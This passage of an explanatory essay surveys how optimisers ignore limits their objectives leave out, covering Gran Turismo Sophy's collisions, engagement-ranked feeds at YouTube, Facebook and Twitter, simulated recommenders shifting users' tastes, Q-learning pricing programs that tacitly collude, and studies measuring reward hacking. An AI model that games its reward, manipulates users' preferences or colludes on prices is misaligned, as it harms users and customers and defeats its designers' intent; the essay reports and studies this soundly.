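After more changes to the network, the rewards and the training opponents, Sophy won the rematch on 21 October by 104 to 52. At Sarthe, which had the most incidents, the stewards gave the agents two penalties for excessive contact and the humans one penalty and two warnings. From so few rulings, we can conclude only that the agents drove about as cleanly as their opponents, and possibly a little worse.

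Wurman and colleagues also tested the effect of the collision penalties by training versions of the October agent without some or all of them and racing these against the original. The new versions were notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike. This is better evidence for default ruthlessness than the boat race or the surfing, because the agent was doing the intended task properly, by racing to win, and still hit other drivers more when it wasn't penalised for it.

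The finished agent is also good evidence that engineers can teach an optimiser to respect a limit that nobody has managed to write down, and still keep it competitive. The team relied on selection as well as the reward. Training produced thousands of slightly different policies, which the team filtered by lap time and collisions before running the remaining ones through a set of driving tests. A committee watched videos and chose the policies that seemed both fast and well behaved. The finalists raced each other and then the test drivers, whose opinions counted in the final choice. Even so, nothing the committee tried got the agents cleanly through the crowded start at Sarthe. The team used a separate, gentler policy for the first 2,100 metres, and the leading agent still collided with a human driver in the first few corners.

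People could recognise bad driving within minutes, long before they could define it. Each failed version used some training time but damaged no real cars. The agent controlled only its steering and speed, on three tracks, and the game reported every contact. As Wurman remarked, Sophy can't talk to other players, which rules out many ways of behaving badly towards them.

New expectations kept emerging even within those bounds. Before Sophy's release in Gran Turismo 7 in February 2023, Polyphony Digital wanted it to model good racing style. The agent had been using the full width of the track, sometimes with two tyres on the grass. The rules allowed this, but a real racing car couldn't drive quite like that, so the team changed the training again to keep the agent between the lines.

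## What happened when the optimiser acted on people, in recommendation and pricing?

Gran Turismo Sophy raced a few people at a time, and stewards judged its collisions. A recommender system can pick posts or videos for billions of people, and nobody reviews most of its choices. But the companies that run recommenders constantly test changes, so these cases come with measurements that the robot and game cases mostly lack.

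### How a recommender ranks items

When someone opens a feed, the system gathers candidate items and predicts what this person would do with each one. It combines the predictions into a score and shows the highest scores first:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × (expected viewing time) + …

Suppose a feed ranks posts by the chance of a like, with a weight of 1, plus the chance of a comment, with a weight of 30. A friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.23. A post insulting the reader's football team has a 2% chance of each and scores 0.62, so the feed shows it first, without accounting for whether the reader is glad to see it.

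Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. They write that a full ranking formula often has hundreds of extra terms. They add that "the platform maximises X" can mean that X is part of the ranking score, a number used to decide whether to launch a change after a test of a week or two, a team's goal for the next six to twelve months, or a company-wide goal, such as daily users. The ranking program maximises only the score, but people choose the score's weights, usually with the other three uses of X in mind.

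### YouTube moves from clicks to surveys

YouTube's recommender once relied heavily on clicks. According to YouTube, staff realised in 2011 that a click didn't mean someone had watched the video. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on several promising titles and each time find somebody in a bedroom talking about the match, yet every click counted as a success.

In 2012 YouTube added watch time to the signals it used to recommend videos, and views immediately fell by 20%. Cunningham and colleagues cite YouTube's report that more users kept returning in the long run. But watch time, like views, is only a proxy for what viewers value. People stay up late watching videos they later regret, and a YouTube director quoted by PPC Land describes viewers who keep watching for a payoff that never comes.

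YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people answer surveys, so a model predicts everyone else's ratings, and staff check its predictions against survey answers they kept out of its training. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the recommender's focus had switched to satisfaction in 2016.

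Satisfaction is an incomplete measure too, since some viewers are delighted by videos claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube pays people to judge the quality of videos, trains classifiers on their judgements and demotes what the classifiers flag. When it demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. In 2019 it began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. In the US, watch time from recommendations of these videos fell by 70%, counting only channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. These are YouTube's own figures, and it gives none for the effect of the surveys.

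### Facebook rewards arguments

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family, which he said was better for people than passively watching videos. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to examine the change and what followed. Facebook was also responding to a fall in comments, likes and reshares throughout 2017. It scored "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, giving one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment.

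Facebook took some care in choosing the weights. According to a wire story carried by KEYT, it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who they were interacting with than about whether the interaction was a comment or a share. But the score still counted furious comments as meaningful.

The ranking program was only part of what went wrong, because publishers and political parties changed what they posted in response to it. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. The robot builders never had this problem, because the Lego bricks their robots handled didn't adapt to the reward.

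Facebook's staff had several warnings. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* recounts that when the company gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like in 2017, an employee predicted more controversial content. In surveys in the summer of 2018, many users felt their feeds had got worse. That autumn, the head of BuzzFeed complained by email that divisive posts were outperforming everything else his company made. Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a ‘Like’* reports that data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic material.

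On the company's main measures, though, the change worked. Tests in August 2018 found that people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal comparison with users who had not received the change, which found 0.5% more people reporting the highest level of satisfaction. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. Those comparisons could easily have missed the harm, because users in both groups were reading posts by publishers who had already adapted to the change.

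In spring 2020, Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts for the comments and shares they were likely to collect as people passed them on. Early tests had shown that this reduced the spread of false content. Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version, but according to a colleague's memo he would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI [meaningful social interactions] impact". By September 2020 an emoji reaction earned between zero and two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts.

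This came partly from the optimiser and partly from the company's decisions. The ranking program put divisive posts first because they drew comments and its score included no penalty for divisiveness, which is the disregard Byrnes describes. By 2019, however, staff had stated, with evidence, that civility should be a limit, and management still kept the weights for most topics because changing them might have reduced engagement.

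### Did Twitter users want what the ranking showed them?

Outsiders rarely know what a feed would have contained under a different ranking. Twitter was an exception, because users could switch to a list of the newest tweets from accounts they followed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) studied 806 American users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking chose for each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed, and participants rated both sets in random order.

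The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings varied.

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side afterwards | −0.17 |
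| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the engagement feed overall, but on politics the ranking selected angrier tweets that they wanted less.

Milli and colleagues simulated one remedy, ranking by what people say they want, by re-ordering about 20 tweets per person according to their answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it had dropped tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Stated preferences had therefore also left out a concern about hostility, which the researchers had to add. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the feed becoming more one-sided.

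The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covers two weeks of a ranking system that has since changed. 404 Media (2026) reports on newer research finding that the feed on X (formerly Twitter) still prioritises engagement.

### Changing the ranking for months

William Brady and colleagues tested whether a different feed would change people, which ratings of single tweets can't show. They used Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how they randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election: a chronological feed, an engagement feed, or a feed that demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters. The engagement feed contained about 37% more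 moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile, but they posted and liked much as the others did. The third feed contained less toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than the engagement feed's users did.

The largest experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), used a browser extension to show 9,386 people either their normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives for six months. The alternatives made changes such as promoting constructive posts or adding reliable news. On average, they narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, which would undo about two and a half years of the gap's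 average growth in the US.

Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. So on X, at least on desktop computers, the existing ranking may have reduced civility without increasing the time users spent there. But users of the alternative rankings reported slightly worse experiences, mainly those who were shown added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

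Other experiments have found less. Stray and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which switching X users between algorithmic and chronological feeds did not change how they felt about the other party. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 had similar null results, though chronological ranking increased the share of untrustworthy content on Facebook by 70%, because the normal ranking also included quality terms. Feeds affect what people see, but their measured effects on attitudes are small. These experiments change the feeds of a few thousand readers and leave publishers' incentives alone, so they can't detect the kind of damage Facebook's staff found.

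### A recommender that changes what people want

A system that optimises only for the next click favours clickbait. Optimising over a longer period helps with that but creates an incentive to change users' tastes. Suppose football fans click more predictably than people with broad tastes. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over many visits could then score higher by gradually turning its users into football fans. Each later click would look like evidence of a satisfied user. Chatbots trained on user approval raise a similar worry.

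Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, demonstrated the effect with simulated users. A user's taste was a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130°. The researchers made users choose more predictably in certain other directions, especially around 270°, so a recommender could earn more by moving them there. They trained one recommender to look only at the next choice and others to look further ahead. Then they scored the items that users chose in three ways:

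| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by original tastes | Value by "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

"Natural" tastes are those the users would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The long-horizon system earned 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, but its users were choosing items that were worth nothing to them by their original tastes. The short-horizon system also shifted tastes, though less. The last row shows the result of adding the other two measures to the objective. This protected the users' tastes but reduced engagement by 30% compared with the long-horizon system, a larger drop than the "slight expense" that Carroll and colleagues mention. The approach still worked when the researchers replaced the true rules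 of taste change with a model learned from simulated click records.

The simulation involved no real people. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the incentive to manipulate preferences would show, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how often recommenders do this in practice. Platforms do use reinforcement learning to increase long-term engagement, so the incentive exists outside the simulation, but there is little observed evidence of the effect. Milli and colleagues note that studies found viewers often reached extreme YouTube videos through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had earlier suspected YouTube of leading viewers there step by step.

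### Pricing programs that learned to punish

A recommender's objective is usually a stand-in for what the company wants, but a pricing program can use the company's actual goal, profit, as its reward. Customers are then harmed by whatever that reward leaves out.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing firms whose prices were set by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program kept a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run profit from charging price a in situation s, where the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices, the table had 3,375 entries. After each period the program updated one of them:

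new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [profit + δ × (highest Q in the next situation)]

Here α controls how quickly each program learns, and δ how much weight it gives to future profit. The programs could not communicate, and their only information about the market was past prices and their own profits. At first they chose prices at random.

The two pricing programs charged well above the competitive price. On a scale where 0 is the profit under ordinary competition and 1 is the profit of a perfect cartel, their profits were between 0.7 and 0.9. To find out why neither undercut the other, the researchers forced one program to lower its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods. This response made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the programs put little weight on future profits (δ =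 0.35), their extra profit dropped to 0.16, much of which could have come from the coarse list of prices available to them. Adding competitors weakened the collusion but didn't end it, as profits were still 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

This pricing case fits Byrnes's claim better than most of the game-playing cases do. The reward was exactly what a firm would want, and no one had told the programs to collude or to avoid colluding. They exploited no bug, and their extra profit came from higher prices.

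The simulation is less convincing as a forecast. In a typical setting, the programs took 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years at one price change an hour, or about 19 months at one a minute. Prices started to rise much earlier, though, and Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that a newer algorithm can settle within 50,000 periods. But the threat of punishment made a price cut unprofitable in only 36% of his simulations. In the others, a firm could typically have gained a few hundredths of a percent by undercutting, so prices stayed high partly because the programs had missed this small gain. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) adds that this research deals almost entirely with identical firms, usually only two, running the same algorithm.

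That paper also summarises the evidence from real markets. In Germany, profit margins at petrol stations rose when both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Other work found pricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Firms rarely disclose how their software works, so these studies are better evidence that prices rose than that the programs learned to punish each other.

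### Checks before and after a launch

Surveys are now a common way to put neglected outcomes into a ranking score. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham's workshop used surveys about individual items. Predictions of users' answers can be poor, and one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. The wording of the questions also matters, because almost anything can seem "worth your time".

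Companies also use guardrail metrics, which are numbers that a change must not worsen by more than a set amount. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) gives the rule for an advertising marketplace. A new policy π is eligible only if

G_k(π) ≥ −τ_k for every guardrail k,

where G_k is the change in metric k and τ_k is the largest drop the company will tolerate. One of its guardrails requires a policy to keep at least 97% of the estimated value to advertisers, however much it would gain elsewhere. Some companies are less strict. In *AgentX* (2026), where AI agents run experiments on a commercial recommender, a severe drop blocks the change, a moderate one sends it to human reviewers, and some metrics are only monitored.

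A guardrail is a hard constraint on what the company launches, but the ranking program can still trade anything for a higher score. The protection also depends on which metrics management picks. When Zuckerberg refused to accept a material loss of MSI, an engagement metric, he was in effect using engagement as a guardrail against a safety fix. Small losses that a guardrail allows can also add up. If a hundred launches each lower a metric by 0.1%, it ends up almost 10% lower.

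A long-running holdout group can reveal such a decline, because its members keep the old version while everyone else gets the changes. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, gathered experience from 15 platforms and found that short tests usually predict the direction of long-term effects correctly. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. Participants in the study thought that published accounts exaggerate how often results reverse, because reversals make better stories.

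Facebook removed some content-quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. A two-week test would have favoured removing the terms. However, *SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, warns that most long-term tests of this kind, called holdouts, end without anyone learning anything.

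All these checks work best when neglecting people eventually loses the company users or money. A pricing program that had learned to collude could pass them, because profit would be higher both in the short test and a year later. Protection for customers would have to come from outside the firm, but Calvano and colleagues point out that competition policy typically targets only explicit agreements.

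## How common is it outside the well-known anecdotes?

People retell the stories of the circling boat and the flipped Lego brick because they are funny, while uneventful projects go unreported. A hundred such stories could come from a field where one project in three goes wrong, or one in ten thousand. To estimate the rate, someone has to choose projects without regard to how they turned out.

### A list of striking cases

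Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind keeps the best-known collection of specification gaming examples. In April 2018 she combined several people's lists into a spreadsheet of 30 examples, with a form for submitting more. Krakovna and colleagues reported around 60 examples in April 2020. An undated copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 74 lines including headings, so it contains at most about 70 examples.

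The list collects examples from other people and was never a survey. Krakovna estimated that she had spent about ten hours on it in its early years, mostly putting those examples into a common format. Its growth also depends on publicity. According to a comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a forum post about the list, a number of new submissions arrived after a burst of attention.

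Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples shows how varied the failures are. The objection that a designer could simply close the loophole is less convincing after fifty examples than after one, because most of the loopholes look obvious only in hindsight. But the list can't show how common the failures are, because nobody knows how many projects it was drawn from. Krakovna also includes only cases that fit the definition of specification gaming, which would usually exclude an agent that did its job properly but broke something along the way.

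### Nineteen papers on self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) chose their cases by topic. They collected every paper on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving that they could find in the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and added some from respected venues that specialise in driving, for a total of 19. They studied ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward and training set-up, so they had to write to the researchers behind the other nine.

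They then applied eight checks, treating a failure on any of the top four in this table as a fault in the reward and a failure on any other as a warning.

| Check | What counts as failing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewarding a style of driving instead of its results, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 clearly rewarded style; none of the 8 of these studied in detail discussed a guarantee |
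| Preference order | Scoring a crash halfway above staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | Favouring driving at an unacceptable crash rate over staying parked | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | Encouraging a bad habit that trained agents show | No blatant cases, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | Leaving out something people care about | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Counting the same outcome twice | No count |
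| Trial and error | Tuning the reward after watching agents learn | All 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | Omitting part of the reward or set-up from the paper | 9 of 10 |

Rewarding a car for good driving habits can be dangerous because those habits have exceptions. One reward function had a small penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage the car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving erratically.

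The preference check gave the most surprising result. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives one point for each metre of progress. Knox and colleagues estimate that on a one-kilometre trip, finishing earns 1,003 points, crashing halfway earns 501 and staying parked earns nothing. An agent trained on this reward still has a reason not to crash, because it loses the remaining 500 points if the trip ends early, much as the coffee robot avoids the cat to protect its wheel. The flaw matters when the agent has to choose between a risky drive and staying parked.

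### How many crashes is a trip worth?

Knox and colleagues measured that trade-off by finding each reward's indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. One of their examples is a reward that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for getting a car through an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points for every step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Suppose the crossing is 20 metres long and takes 4 seconds, and a parked car waits until the 20-second time limit. The totals are then

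- crossing safely: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crashing halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- staying parked: −100 × 0.01 = −1.

If p is the chance of crossing safely, driving and staying parked score the same when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p = 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835. With any better chance than that, the agent scores more by driving. It should therefore set off even if it will crash in almost one attempt out of six. At that rate it completes about five crossings, plus half of a failed one, for every crash. This comes to 0.11 kilometres per crash, or about nine crashes per kilometre.

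The figure per kilometre is a little unfair, since a car on an ordinary journey spends little of its distance turning at intersections. One crash in six crossings is intolerable all the same. The strictest of the nine rewards has its indifference point at about one crash per kilometre, which is some 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine was written for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

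The designers would have to raise the crash penalty from 10 points to about 180,000 to bring the intersection reward's indifference point down to one crash in 100,000 crossings. A beginner trained with that penalty might never move, like the Gran Turismo agent that pulled over and waited for everyone to pass. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives well, or raising the penalty gradually as the agent improves. Some of the low penalties may come from designers who needed their agents to practise and who would never have put such a car on a road.

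Faulty rewards were close to universal in this sample, but it is much less clear how often they caused bad driving. Most of the eight papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely did not report how much reward the trained agents earned, so it is hard to tell whether a collision came from the reward or from poor learning. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes, perhaps because the designers had caught them during trial and error. A later survey of driving rewards, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), found no other general framework for validating a reward and described checking by hand for unintended incentives as impractical in a task as complex as driving.

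### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Driving is hard to specify, so these designers might have done better on an easier problem. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, most of them doctoral students, an hour to train an agent on a tiny grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. Its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry.

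Participants wrote a reward by assigning a number to each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Giving one point for every fed step and zero otherwise would have matched the goal exactly, and any of the available algorithms could have learned from it, but 97% of participants added something to speed up learning. Booth and colleagues worked out the best policy for each submitted reward and found that 53% of the rewards failed to encode the task.

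The usual mistake was to judge each state separately. One participant assigned 1 to being fed and not thirsty, which seemed best, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being fed but thirsty, and −1 to being hungry and thirsty, which seemed worst. Each number looks sensible alone, but the agent maximises the total. If the food is nine steps from the water, then even on a lucky trip the agent earns 0.3 for each of nine steps on the way there, about 1 for each of ten steps of eating, and roughly −1 for each of nine thirsty steps back, for a total of 3.7 over 28 steps. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking for those 28 steps, it earns 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, so the best policy under this reward is to drink for ever and never eat.

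Of the 30 experts, 83% ranked states in this way, while only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. A designer could easily miss the mistake in a test run. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted rewards were correct, but only 47% were when the two were as far apart as possible. The layout changed at random with each new agent, so a designer who got easy layouts would have seen the agent eat and assumed the reward was right.

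Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, where a reward suits one learning algorithm but works badly with others. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had tried but not submitted another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. A reward that looks safe after tuning may therefore have been tested only against the behaviour of one algorithm.

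The two studies are not independent, because Knox and two of his co-authors worked on both, and a one-hour exercise with students may overstate the errors a professional team would make. Both still give good reason to think that hand-written objectives are usually wrong somewhere. Byrnes's claim depends on this, because an optimiser that ignores everything outside its objective does little damage if the objective is complete. But a wrong objective doesn't always cause wider harm, since an agent that drinks for ever fails at its task without harming anyone else.

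### Two estimates of about one in five

To measure how often a wrong objective makes things worse, researchers need to know the right one. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) therefore generated small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, and drew a random "true" reward for each. They mixed it with another random reward in varying proportions to make ten proxies, then optimised each proxy increasingly hard. The experiments produced 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. In the rest, it was as high under full optimisation as at any earlier point.

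Karwowski and colleagues explain the falls by showing that finding the best policy in such a world is a linear program. As with Dantzig's diets, the best solution lies at a corner, and optimising a proxy that differs enough from the true reward leads to a different corner. Their count includes any fall, however slight. It is also based on random proxies, unlike the rewards people write. A human designer might do better by aiming for the right thing, or worse by making the same mistake in every state.

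In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) looked for hacking in more familiar settings. They ran five algorithms in 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots, and report hacking in 23.7% of the 15,247 episodes (single attempts at a task) they analysed. Three experts labelled 2,156 of these episodes and found hacking in 21.3%. They found it more often in Atari games (28.7%) than in the simulated robots (16.2%), and rated fewer than 4% of the instances critical.

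The 23.7% figure depends mostly on six automatic detectors. Nobody checked the other 13,091 episodes by hand, and an episode counted as hacking if at least three detectors flagged it. Several detectors look for anything statistically unusual. One flags odd sequences of actions, another flags extreme scores, and a third has its threshold set to flag the strangest tenth of the reward patterns in its training data. An agent that suddenly became good at Pong might set off more than one of them. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that this labelling is circular and call the larger figure exploratory.

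The experts' figure is better, but it also has problems. Shihab and colleagues built three of the 15 environments to provoke hacking. A panel of five people decided each task's true objective, which for the simulated robots included energy efficiency. A robot rewarded for speed could therefore count as a hacker if it ran fast but wasted energy. That is closer to ignoring an unstated limit than to exploiting a loophole, but the percentage counts both together. One category of hacking also includes navigation agents that take inefficient routes, though these agents may just be bad at navigating.

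It is also unclear which episodes the rate describes. Fifteen environments, five algorithms and ten random seeds would make 750 training runs, with an average of about 20 episodes from each. Yet the paper reports that hacking starts between episodes 200 and 800, so the rate must depend heavily on which part of training the episodes came from. In one passage, the paper describes all 2,156 labelled episodes as free of hacking. The 21.3% is too unreliable to use as a general rate, and its closeness to Karwowski's 19.3% is probably a coincidence, since the two studies counted different things.

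### Agents that learn nothing

Many builders in the 2010s complained instead that their agents didn't work. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) described his experience at Google Brain and what he had heard from colleagues. He expected to reproduce one published algorithm in two or three weeks, but it took six because of software bugs. After fixing them, he trained the algorithm ten times to balance a pendulum, changing only the random seed. Three of the runs failed, and he wrote that a 30% failure rate "counts as working".

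Irpan thought that "reward hacking is the exception". Much more often, he wrote, an agent settles into a poor local optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve, even though a very different one would score far better. In one of his examples, a simulated two-legged robot earned reward for running speed and learned to move along on its back. He guessed that it first learned to fall forward, which earned more than standing still, and then to flip, which earned a little more. After that, he thought, learning to push itself along upside down was easier than learning to get up.

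That robot was failing to maximise its reward, since running on its feet would have earned more, but a video of it could pass for specification gaming. Agents that do too little can be harder to classify. One of Irpan's colleagues trained an agent to navigate a room, and it left the permitted area immediately, which ended the attempt. Penalties were common in the room and rewards were hard to reach, so the agent did better by leaving quickly with a score of zero. Although it only quit, it had learned what its reward encouraged.

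Irpan's account is now out of date. Two years later, Tessler wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that better algorithms and large-scale parallel training let agents find good solutions consistently, and that failures from an unlucky random seed were no longer a major issue. But Tessler found that one popular algorithm, which had reportedly failed on a simulated humanoid, needed some tuning before it could compete with the best. Since then, training has become reliable enough for humanoid robots to learn to walk in 15 minutes.

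Irpan's failures are compatible with Byrnes's claim, which covers only algorithms that work. A robot stuck on its back gives no more weight to the floor or its own motors than one that runs well, but it is too bad at its task for this to matter much. Reliable training removes some of the accidental protection that incompetence provides, because stronger agents can find exploits that weaker ones miss, as Pan and colleagues' larger traffic agents did.

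Irpan's account weakens Byrnes's appeal to the experience of people who built these systems in the 2010s. Irpan, who was one of them, agrees with Byrnes only in part. He wrote that reward exploits "happen all the time" and that he found it useful to imagine deep reinforcement learning as "a demon that's deliberately misinterpreting your reward" and looking for the laziest local optimum available. A typical builder of that period probably spent much more time getting agents to do anything useful than restraining agents that did too much.

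In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts had designed their latest reward by trial and error. This fits Byrnes's remark that gentler behaviour takes deliberate effort, but many of the experts' adjustments were probably meant to make the agent learn faster, as they were on the hungry agent's grid. Experiments that remove a safeguard from a working agent, as Sony AI did with the collision penalties, are therefore better evidence for Byrnes's claim than the recollections he appeals to.

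## Can a penalty or constraint in training make an agent respect a limit?

Sony AI penalised its racing agent for collisions, which the agent would otherwise have ignored. Many designers start with a penalty, but it works only if it is the right size. Suppose a delivery car can learn three styles of driving, and an incident might be a scraped bumper or a cyclist forced to swerve. The table shows how many points each style scores per trip with no penalty, and with penalties of 5, 20 or 50 points per incident.

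| Style | Incidents per trip | No penalty | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 20 | Penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Brisk | 0.05 | 12 | 11.75 | 11 | 9.5 |
| Reckless | 0.30 | 15 | 13.5 | 9 | 0 |

The car drives recklessly if the penalty is below 12, briskly if it is between 12 and 40, and cautiously if it is above 40. The size of the penalty is a poor guide to its effect. Raising it from 11 to 13 prevents five out of six incidents, but a further increase to 39 changes nothing. The thresholds also depend on the rewards. If a new delivery schedule lets reckless driving earn 18 points, a penalty of 20 no longer prevents it, because reckless driving then scores 18 − 20 × 0.30 = 12 and brisk driving scores 11.

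Finding good penalties gets much harder when there are several limits. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with a simulated video-game-style character. It had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven penalties for each limit, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. When the marker was the only limit, every penalty produced an agent that obeyed it. With the marker and the lava, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that respected both limits and navigated well. With all three limits, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer search might have found a combination that worked, but each trial required training another agent for three million steps.

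### Guidance that leaves the goal unchanged

Designers also add rewards to help an agent learn faster, and these can accidentally change what it learns to do, as they did with the circling bicycle. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of extra reward that cannot have this effect. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the destination. An agent that moves from s to s′ by taking action a then receives an extra

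F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

If γ is 1, the extra reward at each step is the change in potential. Over a complete trip, these rewards add up to the final potential minus the starting one, whatever route the agent took, so an agent that rides in a circle gets no net extra reward. With discounting, the best action is still the best, because the proof in Klassen's slides shows that the long-run value of every action in a situation s changes by the same amount, −Φ(s). Nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

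For the same reason, potential-based shaping can't supply a value that the reward left out. Suppose the delivery car's designers give a potential of −100 to every situation that follows an incident. The car loses 100 points when it hits something. But the theorem requires the potential to return to zero when the trip ends, so the car gets the 100 points back, and reckless driving is still the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other form of extra reward could change the best policy in some environment, and a designer who wants to add a missing limit needs to change the best policy.

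Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is. The agent starts with a better guess and corrects it from the same experience. But *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that shaping only marginally sped up learning on a humanoid robot, although the shaped rewards were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them.

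### A cap instead of a price

The delivery company may care less about the price of an incident than about how many there are. It could say that the car must average no more than 0.10 incidents per trip and should otherwise earn as much as it can. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of situations, actions, the probability that an action in one situation leads to another, and a reward for each step. The constrained version, whose standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds one or more costs, each with a limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the problem as

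maximise J(π), subject to J_C₁(π) ≤ d₁, …, J_Cₘ(π) ≤ dₘ.

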